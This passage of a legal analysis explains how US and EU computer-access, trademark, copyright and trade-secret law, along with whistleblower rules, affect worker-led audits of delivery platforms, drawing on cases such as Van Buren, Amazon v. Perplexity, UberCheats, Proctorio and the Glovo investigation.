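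The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act. A person exceeds their access by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them, such as a folder they have no right to open, but not by entering an open part for a forbidden purpose. A courier who opens her own pay history to help with an audit is therefore in a strong position, even if the platform's terms let her use the app only for deliveries.

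The Court did not decide whether a written rule can close part of a computer, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. This question matters a great deal to auditors.

hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block it. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that hiQ had probably not acted "without authorization", because a page that anyone can open without a password has no barrier to get past. The court also warned that letting companies decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies".

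hiQ still lost. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping and fake accounts, and in November 2022 a federal judge ruled that it had broken the agreement. The following month hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping the site. The CFAA ruling protected it from one kind of claim and had no effect on the contract.

A scraper who hasn't logged in may also avoid liability under the contract. In January 2024 the same judge, Edward Chen, ruled against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in its suit against Bright Data, the scraping company that X also sued. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted Meta's terms. But Chen read those terms as governing what people do while using their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything while logged in. Meta soon dropped the case. The decision depended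 on Meta's wording, and another platform could write broader terms, although it would then have to show that a visitor without an account had agreed to them.

These rulings help people who study social media more than they help workers, because anyone can see a public post but a courier's pay and job offers appear only after she logs in. A platform can also move its public pages behind a login, which gives it a technical barrier and a contract with anyone who logs in.

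### Test accounts

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job-seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and sued the US attorney general because they feared prosecution. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) compares the method to older civil rights tests, in which pairs of people of different races asked about the same flat.

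Judge John Bates held that breaking a website's terms in this way would not be a crime under the CFAA. He wrote that the opposite reading would risk turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Since the researchers' plan was lawful, he dismissed their case as moot. But Bates sat in a trial court, so his reading does not bind other judges, and it does not stop a platform from deleting fake accounts or suing for breach of contract. Fake accounts on a work platform could also cause problems that did not arise in *Sandvig*. A tester who ordered groceries and cancelled would waste a courier's time, and one who posed as a courier might have to pass an identity check with false documents, which could be an offence under other laws.

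### Who gains access when software does the work?

Many audit tools work through a worker's own account, which the worker is allowed to use, but the platform may have told the toolmaker to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit sided with Facebook against a company whose service brought people's social media accounts together in one place. The service's users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts, but Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that their consent no longer protected Power Ventures once Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Any platform could apparently make an audit tool illegal by sending its maker a similar letter.

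In August 2026 the same court reached a different result in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent that can do tasks such as finding and buying a product. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site. Perplexity refused, and Masnick (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit* that the company got round Amazon's blocking by not identifying the agent's traffic. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute, and in March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from customers' accounts.

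The appeal turned on how data moved between three computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe the steps:

1. The customer asks the agent to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
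3. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
5. The customer's browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and that the agent is a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and here the customer did that with the agent's help. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals. It lifted the ban, and the California claim failed for the same reason as the CFAA claim.

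Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

The ruling should help anyone who builds audit software. Suppose a union writes a browser extension that runs on a courier's laptop, reads the pay page she has opened and sends the figures to the union. On the court's reasoning, the courier, not the union, accesses the platform, even if the union has received a letter telling it to stop. Ad Observer and AlgorithmWatch's add-on worked similarly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* called the decision a win for independent journalism and research, though the institute had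 supported Perplexity in the case. Nayar, writing for EFF, noted that developers who ask the foundation for legal advice often worry about the CFAA even when their tools only help other people use a website.

A different design could lose that protection. If couriers gave the union their passwords, and the union's server logged in each night to download their pay, the server would be connecting directly to the platform. If the platform then sent a cease-and-desist letter, the arrangement would look much more like the one in Power Ventures. An AI agent that runs in a remote data centre raises the same problem, because the courier's own computer may not be involved. The judges also suggested that the answer might change if the agent acted more independently or the company had more control over it.

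The decision also concerned only a temporary ban, so the judges were estimating who would probably win. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Only the western states in the Ninth Circuit have to follow the decision, though these include California, where many platforms have their headquarters.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as a great improvement on the one it replaced. But in comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now go after the customers themselves. The same question arises for workers. A CFAA claim against a courier would be difficult, because *Van Buren* protects someone who enters an account that is open to her. A contract claim would be easier, since the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access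 through its terms of service. A work platform would hardly need to sue, because it could close her account.

### UberCheats and trademark law

Armin Samii, a courier for Uber Eats in Pittsburgh, accepted a delivery that the app listed as a six-minute trip. He cycled about four miles, partly up one of the city's steepest hills, and Uber paid him for one mile. In August 2020 he released UberCheats, an extension for Google's Chrome browser that let other couriers check their own trips. According to Vice's *Uber Shuts Down App That Told Drivers If Uber Underpaid Them*, the extension read the start and end points from a courier's pay statement, asked Google Maps for the distance between them, and compared that with the distance Uber had paid for. Samii guessed that Uber sometimes measured distance in a straight line.

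The tool reportedly found underpayment on about 17 percent of some 6,000 deliveries. As in the Shipt audit, the users were volunteers, so the share among all couriers may have been lower. Google's distance could also be wrong for a particular trip, for example if it followed a road that a cyclist would avoid. Such an error could explain a gap of a few hundred metres, but probably not a gap of three miles on a four-mile trip.

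Uber complained to Google that the name UberCheats infringed its trademark and might lead people to think the extension was an Uber product. Uber did not challenge the figures. On 15 February 2021 Google told Samii that it was removing the extension from its store.

Trademark law mainly prevents buyers from being confused about who made a product, so it usually allows people to name a company in order to criticise it. American courts call this nominative fair use. The Ninth Circuit set out the conditions in a 1992 case about newspapers that had run telephone polls about the band New Kids on the Block. The user must need the name to identify the subject, use no more of the trademark than necessary, and do nothing to suggest that the owner approves. An audit called *How Uber Underpays Couriers* would easily meet these conditions, unless its cover displayed Uber's logo so prominently that the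 report looked official.

UberCheats was a harder case because Samii had used Uber's trademark in his product's name. In a 2023 case about a dog toy that imitated a Jack Daniel's bottle, the Supreme Court held that a joke gets no special First Amendment protection when someone uses another company's trademark to brand their own goods. A court then applies the ordinary test of whether buyers are likely to be confused. Uber could have pointed out that "UberCheats" is only two letters longer than "Uber Eats", but Samii had the better argument, since few people would expect Uber to release a product that accuses it of cheating.

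Google had little reason to work out who was right. A store can become liable if it keeps supplying a product after learning that it infringes a trademark, but it normally risks nothing by removing a lawful product, because its contract with developers allows it to. Samii could have relaunched under another name, but he refused and appealed to both companies. The extension reportedly returned to the store after the appeal. Until then, couriers could not install it, even though Uber had not had to prove its claim.

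### Copyright and takedown notices

Copyright protects expression, such as computer code, text or images, but not facts or methods. A courier's pay is a fact, and a pay formula such as Shipt's old one is a method, so an audit can publish both. A report risks infringing copyright when it reproduces the platform's code, screens or training material.

Even then, fair use may allow it. American courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A report that printed ten lines of an app's code to prove that the app contained a hidden rating would have a good defence, because it would use a small extract for criticism and would not replace the app in the market. A group that posted the whole program would have a much weaker defence.

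A company can have material removed long before a court weighs those factors. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it sends a notice to the website hosting the material, which usually removes it quickly because it could otherwise lose its immunity from copyright claims. If the person who posted the material sends a counter-notice, the website restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the company has sued. A copyright owner is supposed to consider fair use before sending a notice, but the law penalizes only those who knowingly misrepresent that the material infringes. For a union that has timed its findings for a vote on a pay law, a two-week delay could be as damaging as permanent removal.

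Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, examined Proctorio, a browser extension that monitors students during online exams. He tweeted criticism of it with links to extracts from its code, which was on the computer of anyone who had installed the extension. Proctorio sent takedown notices in 2020, and Twitter removed three of the tweets, then restored them after deciding the notices were incomplete. EFF sued Proctorio on Johnson's behalf, and the two sides settled in 2022.

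### Technical locks

The DMCA also prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person's later actions are lawful. It separately bans supplying tools for breaking such locks. Fair use is often no defence, because the offence is breaking the lock rather than copying the work.

These rules could affect anyone who takes an app apart. EFF argued that DoorDash drivers should be free to extract their tip amounts from the app, even if this meant decrypting a message. Decrypting a message that contains only a tip amount should not violate the ban, since an amount of money is not a copyrighted work. But breaking the encryption on the app's own code to find out how it handles tips might well violate it.

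Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. One allows good-faith research into security flaws. An auditor could probably rely on it to investigate whether a courier app leaks location data, but probably not to investigate unfair pay, which is not a security flaw. In 2024 the Librarian refused a request to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office thought that researchers' main difficulties came from elsewhere, such as terms of service and account closures. The exemptions cover only the person who breaks the lock, so a researcher who can lawfully use a tool may still be unable to share it with a union.

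Companies have begun to use the same ban against scraping. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and several scraping companies, alleging that they had evaded the measures Google uses to keep bots out of its search results, where Reddit posts appear. Google sued one of those companies, SerpApi, two months later on a similar theory. The approach is attractive to a platform because it does not depend on a contract, so a scraper who never logged in has no obvious escape. The platform also doesn't have to prove how much it lost, because the DMCA sets damages of at least $200 for each act. If a court counted every page request separately, an audit that collected 5,000 pages would cost at least

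5,000 × $200 = $1,000,000.

The main objection is that these measures do not restrict access. Anyone can read the pages in an ordinary browser, so a test that screens out bots arguably controls only how fast people collect material. Reddit's theory is also weak because users, not Reddit, generally own the copyright in their posts. A platform would have a stronger claim if people had to log in to see code or images that it owned.

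### *Proctorio v. Linkletter*

Proctorio also sued a critic in Canada. Ian Linkletter was a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, which used Proctorio's software. The software recorded students through their webcams and flagged behaviour it classed as suspicious, such as unusual eye or head movements. In August 2020 Linkletter tweeted links to training videos that Proctorio had made for teachers, because he thought they showed how intrusive the software was. The videos were "unlisted" on YouTube, so they did not appear in searches, but anyone with the link could watch them. He also posted a screenshot from the company's online training site.

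Proctorio sued Linkletter within days for copyright infringement, breach of confidence and bypassing a technical lock. Before hearing his side, a judge granted a temporary injunction against sharing the material. He then asked the court to dismiss the suit under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law, which requires a judge to weigh the value of the speech against the harm the company says it has suffered.

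In March 2022 the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to dismiss the company's claims against Linkletter. The judge accepted that Linkletter had been speaking on a matter of public interest. But he thought the copyright and confidentiality claims had enough merit to continue, and that Linkletter could criticise the software without distributing the company's material. He also narrowed the injunction. The province's Court of Appeal upheld his decision in April 2023.

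The reasoning has some force, because Linkletter could have described the videos or quoted from them. But it understates the value of the links, because Proctorio could have disputed a critic's description of its eye-tracking feature but not its own demonstration. If Linkletter had instead set up a test exam and published how often the software flagged innocent behaviour, he would have needed none of the company's material, and the copyright claim would have had little basis.

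Both courts decided only whether the case could go on. Neither found that Linkletter had infringed copyright or broken a confidence, and no court is known to have done so since. He had been defending himself over a few tweets for more than two and a half years when the appeal failed.

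## Does an audit infringe a trade secret?

A platform that accuses an auditor of infringing a trade secret must prove that the information qualifies as a trade secret and that the auditor acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. It would struggle to prove either against an audit based on workers' own receipts, such as the one at Shipt. It would have a better chance against someone who scraped its website on a huge scale or published a leaked document.

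### What qualifies as a secret

American platforms can sue under the federal DTSA, state law or both. Almost every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979 whose test is very close to the federal one. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business or technical information, including formulas, methods and computer code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

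The people who could profit from the information are mainly competitors. The commentary on the Uniform Act, reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the public but well known to foundries. No foundry can claim it as a trade secret. Likewise, a delivery company could not claim a method of setting pay that its rivals already knew, even if its couriers did not know it.

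The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) uses a similar test. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The preamble adds that the holder should have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. An auditor could argue that a company has no such interest in hiding an illegal practice.

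Much of a platform's system could pass these tests, including its source code, the weights in its scoring formulas and the thresholds at which it flags an account for fraud. The delivery company Glovo provides an unusually clear example, because an Italian regulator has published part of its formula. Glovo gave couriers an "excellence score" that affected how early they could book shifts. In Florence the score was roughly

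(0.45 × deliveries) + (0.05 × attendance) + (0.33 × customer rating) + (0.17 × busy shifts),

with each item marked from 0 to 5. A courier with marks of 4, 5, 3 and 2 would score

(0.45 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) + (0.33 × 3) + (0.17 × 2) = 3.38.

The real system also compared couriers across the city and gave recent work more weight. A rival could have used these weights to copy Glovo's incentives, so Glovo had a plausible claim to secrecy until the regulator published them.

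The pay such a system produces is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. The platform tells each courier what it has paid them, and a rival can learn the going rate by asking couriers, many of whom work for several apps. The platform's record of every payment might qualify as a secret compilation, since it would show a competitor how pay varied by street and hour. But a union that pools its members' receipts compiles its own record without copying the platform's.

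Defendants may underuse the rule that readily ascertainable information is not a trade secret. Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, argues that the rule is often ignored in trade secret cases about technology.

### Lawful ways to discover a secret

Trade secret law protects a company against dishonest conduct but does not give it exclusive rights to what it knows. To stop other people from using an invention they discover themselves, a company needs a patent, which requires it to publish the invention.

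Under the US *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful way of getting the information. The text of the Uniform Act has no such exclusion, but its commentary lists reverse engineering, independent invention, observing a product in public use and reading published literature as proper means. According to the American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering.

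Someone who discovers a secret honestly can also publish it, even though publication destroys the secret. Suppose Glovo's app had shown couriers their marks on all four items as well as their overall score. Because the four weights add up to 100 percent, three couriers with sufficiently different marks could in principle have calculated them with algebra. Rounding and the system's other adjustments would have required data from many more couriers. But they would not have needed a document from inside Glovo, and they could have published the weights.

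EU law likewise allows independent discovery. It also allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. Workers and their representatives can acquire trade secrets by using their legal rights to information and consultation, although they may then have to keep what they learn confidential.

The way an auditor obtains the product can still create legal risk. "Misrepresentation" is an improper means under American law, and under the Uniform Act's commentary a person must acquire the product fairly before reverse engineering it. An investigator who invents a courier's identity to get into an app is therefore at greater risk than one who examines a real courier's phone with the courier's permission.

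### When a contract forbids the test

A platform may try to remove these freedoms through its terms. EntreCourier's *Can I be deactivated for using the old Doordash version 5.63.6* quotes an agreement that DoorDash introduced for its drivers in December 2020. A new section barred drivers from reproducing any portion of the platform without permission, creating "derivative works" from it or exploiting it "in any unauthorized way whatsoever". The blog's author, who is not a lawyer, took this to mean that DoorDash claimed to own all data related to the app. The quoted passages do not mention reverse engineering, and DoorDash may have changed the agreement since.

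Calling data proprietary does not make it a trade secret. If DoorDash tells a driver that a delivery paid $8.50, a contract clause saying DoorDash owns that figure doesn't stop rivals from knowing or easily finding out what such deliveries pay. A clause that clearly required drivers to keep the figure confidential would be a more serious obstacle to an audit, because breaching a valid duty of secrecy can count as "improper means" under trade secret law.

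Breaking an explicit ban on reverse engineering could be trade secret misappropriation as well as a breach of contract. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California treated it as only a breach of contract and dismissed the trade secret claim, but other courts need not agree. The distinction affects how much the auditor could have to pay, because a company suing for breach of contract normally has to prove a foreseeable loss and cannot claim the extra damages available under trade secret law. The ban itself may well be enforceable, since a federal appeals court upheld one in a software licence in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

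In the EU, contractual bans matter more to whether an audit infringes a trade secret. The directive protects someone who tests a product only if they are free from any "legally valid duty" to limit what they acquire. According to its preamble, a contract can ban reverse engineering unless other laws forbid such a ban.

One such law, the EU's Software Directive of 2009, lets a person with the right to use a program observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and makes contrary contract terms void. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that a licence cannot remove this right by restricting the purposes for which the user may study the program. A void term should not count as a legally valid duty, so a courier who watches what an app sends while it runs is in a fairly strong position.

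Decompiling an app, or turning its compiled code back into something a programmer can read, is harder to justify. The Software Directive allows it when it is indispensable for making another program work with the original, and even then limits what the person can do with the information. In 2021 the Court of Justice also allowed a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to fix errors that affected how it worked. An investigation into unfair pay doesn't easily fit either purpose. A union might argue that a hidden pay cut is an error, but the company would answer that the software was working as designed.

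### The Glovo investigation

The Glovo audit relied mainly on watching the courier app while it ran. It began with a dispute in Turin in 2019, when Glovo suspended the accounts of some couriers who had taken part in a march or strike. The Digital Freedom Fund, which gave €44,500 towards the legal work, explains in *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* that the suspensions made researchers at Tracking Exposed suspect surveillance and retaliation. It describes retaliation only as a possibility. The suspensions came before the audit, so they cannot have been punishment for it.

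The researchers analysed the app in 2021 and took their evidence to the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, in 2022. The Garante rejected it as too old. After Tracking Exposed closed, some of the team continued as Reversing.Works. In 2023 they produced new evidence and a technical report that the Garante could check quickly.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) suggests that this research played a smaller and less direct role in the €5 million fine of November 2024 than the fund's summary implies. The authority had opened its own investigation after Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, deactivated his account and its system sent him an automatic message, which the company later called a mistake. Inspectors had visited Foodinho twice before a report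 about the courier app, apparently the one from Reversing.Works, reached the authority on 7 July 2023. The authority added the report to the case and inspected the company again less than three weeks later.

The inspectors could look inside Foodinho's systems, so they could check what the researchers had inferred from outside. They confirmed that the app sent couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers to Braze, a marketing software company. Foodinho told them that Google Maps, which was built into the app, collected couriers' locations even outside their shifts. Foodinho said that its systems received this information but that it did not use it, and that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking. It later acknowledged errors in sending data to other companies, but argued that the recipients were suppliers under contract.

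The inspection also examined the hidden courier rating that AlgorithmWatch had reported. Foodinho first told the inspectors that it did not know what the number meant. The inspection record then describes the number as part of the excellence score, before giving Foodinho's explanation that it was left over from an older version of the app and had been 4.5 for every courier since 2021. The inspectors saw the value 4.5 in the response they checked. They also found a database of ratings based on customer feedback, which Foodinho said it did not use in Italy. If Foodinho's explanation of the 4.5 rating is right, the number the researchers found was real but no longer distinguished good couriers from bad ones.

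According to EDRi, the authority also found violations in Foodinho's automated decisions about couriers and its use of biometric data, so reverse engineering contributed to the case but does not account for the whole fine.

The researchers did not have to publish a valuable formula to present this evidence. A rival would gain little from learning that Glovo sent phone numbers to Braze. Even if a court considered that a trade secret, the EU directive has exceptions for freedom of expression and for revealing illegal activity in the public interest. The researchers' weakest point was that they had posed as a courier, because a company could argue that they had no valid right to use the app.

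Companies can challenge the authority's fines in court. Foodinho challenged an earlier fine of €2.6 million, which the authority imposed in 2021 after a separate investigation. A Milan court annulled that decision in April 2022, but Italy's highest court reversed the annulment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the 2021 decision became final.

### Can scraping be improper means?

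Compulife, an American company, sells software that compares life insurance prices. It keeps the prices in an encrypted database, but anyone can get free quotes from its website. A group of competitors used a program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes and put them on their own sites.

In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a ruling that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret by scraping quotes from a database. Each quote was public, but the database as a whole could still be secret because nobody could collect it by hand. The judges compared the scraping to a case in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to learn how it would work. The flight was legal, but the court in that case still called it an improper way to learn a secret that the owner had taken reasonable steps to protect.

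The judges gave several reasons for treating Compulife's rivals harshly, and these may not apply to an auditor who scrapes public prices, even if the scraping looks similar. The rivals had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their program work, and had taken enough data to threaten its business. One of them had also lied to Compulife to get its software. The court said that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and distinguished this attack from taking "innocent screenshots of a publicly available site". Proskauer, a law firm, says the quotes were taken "to set up a competing service", which is not the purpose of an audit.

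The ruling still leaves auditors unsure how much data they may collect. When the same court first considered the case in 2020, it said that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that using a bot to collect more than a person feasibly could might be. Lawrence and Smith (2020) pointed out this risk at the time in *Webscraping a Publicly Available Database May Constitute Trade Secret Misappropriation*. Neither ruling sets a maximum number of pages. The rulings bind only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, though judges elsewhere may find them persuasive.

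### People who receive a secret from someone else

A group can infringe a trade secret without having taken it. Under the DTSA, it is liable for publishing or using the information if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty by passing it on. EU law applies almost the same test, which is whether the group knew or ought to have known this.

A group's defence can weaken as it learns more about where its information came from. Suppose a union receives an unmarked spreadsheet of pay rules, reasonably believes that the platform has released it, and publishes a summary on Monday. On Tuesday the platform's lawyers send convincing evidence that an employee copied the spreadsheet without permission. The union would have a good defence for the summary but a much weaker one for releasing the full spreadsheet on Wednesday.

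A similar problem can arise in reverse engineering. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English judge to temporarily stop three academics from publishing a paper about weaknesses in a car immobiliser. The academics had extracted the secret algorithm from a program that another company sold online for making car keys, not from Volkswagen or the immobiliser's chip. The judge accepted that examining the chip would have been legitimate, but thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the academics should have realised this. The academics published the paper in 2015, after agreeing to remove one sentence.

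That case involved a carmaker rather than a platform, and the claim was breach of confidence, which then covered trade secrets in England. It still shows that secrecy law can delay academic research for two years. Proctorio's suit against Ian Linkletter also included a claim for breach of confidence. X did not accuse CCDH of taking a trade secret.

### What a court can order

The remedies are severe compared with those for an ordinary breach of terms.

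| | United States, under the DTSA | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before a final decision | A temporary ban on use or disclosure. In extraordinary cases, seizure of property without warning. | A temporary ban on use or disclosure |
| After the company wins | A ban on use or disclosure, and orders to protect the secret | A similar ban, and the destruction or return of documents |
| Money | The company's loss plus any unfair gain, or a reasonable licence fee | Damages under national law |
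| Deliberate wrongdoing | Up to twice the damages on top, and the company's legal fees, if the conduct was wilful and malicious | Depends on national law |
| Abusive claims | The defendant may recover legal fees if the company sued in bad faith | Courts can award the defendant damages or penalise the company |
| Time limit for suing | Three years after the company discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation | Set by each country, up to six years |

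For an auditor, the most immediate danger is a temporary ban that delays a report until the public debate has moved on. In the EU, a judge deciding whether to impose a ban must consider the public interest and fundamental rights. If the company doesn't start a full case within the time allowed, the ban ends at the auditor's request. If the court later finds no infringement, it can order the company to compensate the auditor. In the United States, a company that asks for seizure without warning must show, among other things, that the other side would otherwise hide or destroy the material. That would be hard to show against a university that keeps its research records.

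Damages are harder to predict. Compulife won $184,225.87 for its losses and twice that, $368,451.74, in punitive damages, for a total of $552,677.61 before interest. The DTSA's maximum has the same two-to-one ratio. A non-profit that publishes a pay formula makes no comparable profit, and the platform would have to show that it lost something because the formula became public. It might point to the cost of redesigning the formula. If advertisers or customers leave because the formula is unfair, they are reacting to the findings, and a court might refuse to compensate the platform for that loss, as the judge did in X's case against CCDH.

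The court in Compulife held each defendant liable for the full amount, including a man who had mainly lent his name and insurance licence. If a court applied this rule to an audit by a university and a small union, each could be liable for the full amount. The company would probably pursue whichever had more money.

### Four ways to audit the same platform

Suppose a couriers' union suspects that a delivery platform offers less money to people who accept almost every job. The union could investigate in four ways.

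**Pooled pay receipts.** Three hundred couriers send the union their receipts, and a statistician finds that those who accept more than 90 percent of offers earn 8 percent less for similar trips. The pay rule may be a trade secret, but the union has inferred its effects from information that each courier lawfully held. This is independent derivation under American law and independent discovery under EU law. The platform's best argument would be that the union encouraged couriers to break a valid confidentiality clause, which could be an improper means of acquiring the information. The platform would still have to persuade a court that couriers' own earnings were a trade secret, which seems unlikely.

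**A decompiled app.** A programmer working with one of the couriers decompiles the app and finds a field that records how often the courier accepts jobs. In the United States, this is lawful reverse engineering for trade secret purposes, although the platform could have a separate claim if the courier's contract bans it. The app's technical locks and the copyright in its code could also cause problems. In the EU, the Software Directive does not clearly permit decompiling an app for this purpose, so the union would probably have to rely on an exception such as freedom of expression. The app might not show how pay is calculated, because the calculation probably happens on the platform's servers. If the programmer used a password found in the code to enter those servers, the union would lose the protection for reverse engineering.

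**Mass scraping.** The union wants to compare couriers' pay with what customers are charged, so it collects 2 million delivery prices from the platform's public website. In Florida, the platform could cite *Compulife* and say that the union has taken a secret compilation piece by piece. The union could answer that it deceived nobody and does not compete with the platform. Its position would be stronger with a smaller sample, which would often be enough. If delivery fees typically vary by about $3 around their average, the standard error of an average from 3,600 randomly chosen prices is

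$3 ÷ √3,600 = $0.05.

The estimate would usually be within 10 cents of the true average. Two million prices would make it more precise, but a difference of a fraction of a cent would rarely matter in an argument about couriers' pay.

**A leaked rule book.** A manager sends the union the platform's internal rules, which state the 90 percent threshold and the size of the pay cut. This is the platform's strongest case, because rivals could use the rules, the company has presumably restricted access to them, and the union knows that the manager had a duty to keep them secret. Publishing the rule book would probably be misappropriation unless an exception applies, such as immunity for some whistleblowers or a free-speech limit on court orders. The union could still publish what it had learned from the receipts if it could prove that this work did not depend on the leak. Records dated before the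 manager's message would be good evidence.

### Should these systems be secret?

Companies give two main reasons for keeping algorithms secret. One is that users would game a system they understood. DoorDash used a version of this argument to defend hiding large tips from drivers. The bots that grabbed the best orders on Instacart show that some people will exploit whatever they can learn. The other reason is that competitors would copy a system that had cost a lot to develop. The European Union gives this as a reason for protecting trade secrets, which it considers particularly important to small companies.

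Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies exaggerate the danger of people gaming their algorithms. People can game a system only if they can change what it measures, and this does harm only if it leads to worse decisions. Someone who learns that a lender considers income cannot easily raise theirs, and if they do, they may actually be a better borrower.

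Glovo's formula shows why the answer depends on which item is disclosed. A courier in Florence who learned that customer ratings made up 33 percent of the score might be more polite, and one who learned about busy shifts might work on Saturday evenings. Glovo presumably wanted both. But a courier who learned that attendance counted for only 5 percent might decide it was safe to miss a shift, leaving customers waiting. Disclosing a threshold for detecting fake locations would be more dangerous still, because honest couriers would gain little from knowing it and cheats could stay just below it.

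The copying argument is strongest for source code and trained models, which a rival could use quickly. It is weaker for broad pay rules, because competitors can already study them by recruiting couriers who work for both companies. In EU countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, couriers have a right to know the main parameters and their weights, so a platform there can hardly argue that its business depends on keeping them secret.

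Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, recommends "qualified transparency", in which regulators or independent experts can examine a system without making its details public. The Glovo case was somewhat similar, because inspectors checked the researchers' claims inside the company's own systems. But this approach requires a regulator with enough time and expertise, and the Italian authority turned away the first report.

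*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests a technical alternative. A company could lock in its rule with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents it cannot later alter. It could then prove mathematically that it had applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. A courier could check that the platform had not secretly treated them differently after a strike. But the proof would not show whether the rule was fair, so a formula that cut every striker's pay could pass if the platform applied it consistently.

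## What if the findings rest on inside documents?

An audit that relies on inside documents carries the most legal risk, and most of it falls on the person who supplied the documents. Someone who tests an app from the outside may owe the platform nothing beyond its terms of service. An employee owes the company confidentiality by virtue of working there, and has usually also signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal the company's information. Some have also agreed to a non-disparagement clause, which can forbid them to criticise the company even if what they say is true and reveals no secrets.

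Suppose, as before, that a manager emails a couriers' union the platform's internal pay rules. The platform could dismiss the manager, claim damages for breach of the NDA and sue over the trade secret. If the contract requires arbitration, an arbitrator would hear the contract claim, usually in private. The American law that protects employees who act together over pay would not cover the manager, because it excludes supervisors.

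### The American immunity for whistleblowers

The DTSA's immunity for whistleblowers began as *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret*, an amendment that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley proposed. It protects an individual from liability under federal and state trade secret law. As reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, its main part sets three conditions:

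- The person must disclose the secret to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Disclosure to an official can be direct or indirect.
- They must do so in confidence.
- Their sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing if they file it under seal, which keeps it from the public. A worker who sues an employer over retaliation for a report can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

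The manager could therefore send the pay rules to a state labour department if they suspected that the rules pushed couriers' pay below a legal minimum, and they would not have to prove the violation first. But if the manager thought the rules were unfair but lawful, the immunity would not cover sending them, even to the same department.

It also does not cover giving the rules to a journalist, a union, an advocacy group or the public. Because the disclosure can be indirect, the manager might argue that a union was passing the rules to the labour department on the manager's behalf. That argument would probably fail once the union published the rules, because the disclosure would no longer be in confidence. It would be safer for the manager to consult a lawyer who works with the union, provided the lawyer did not share the rules with the union's campaigners.

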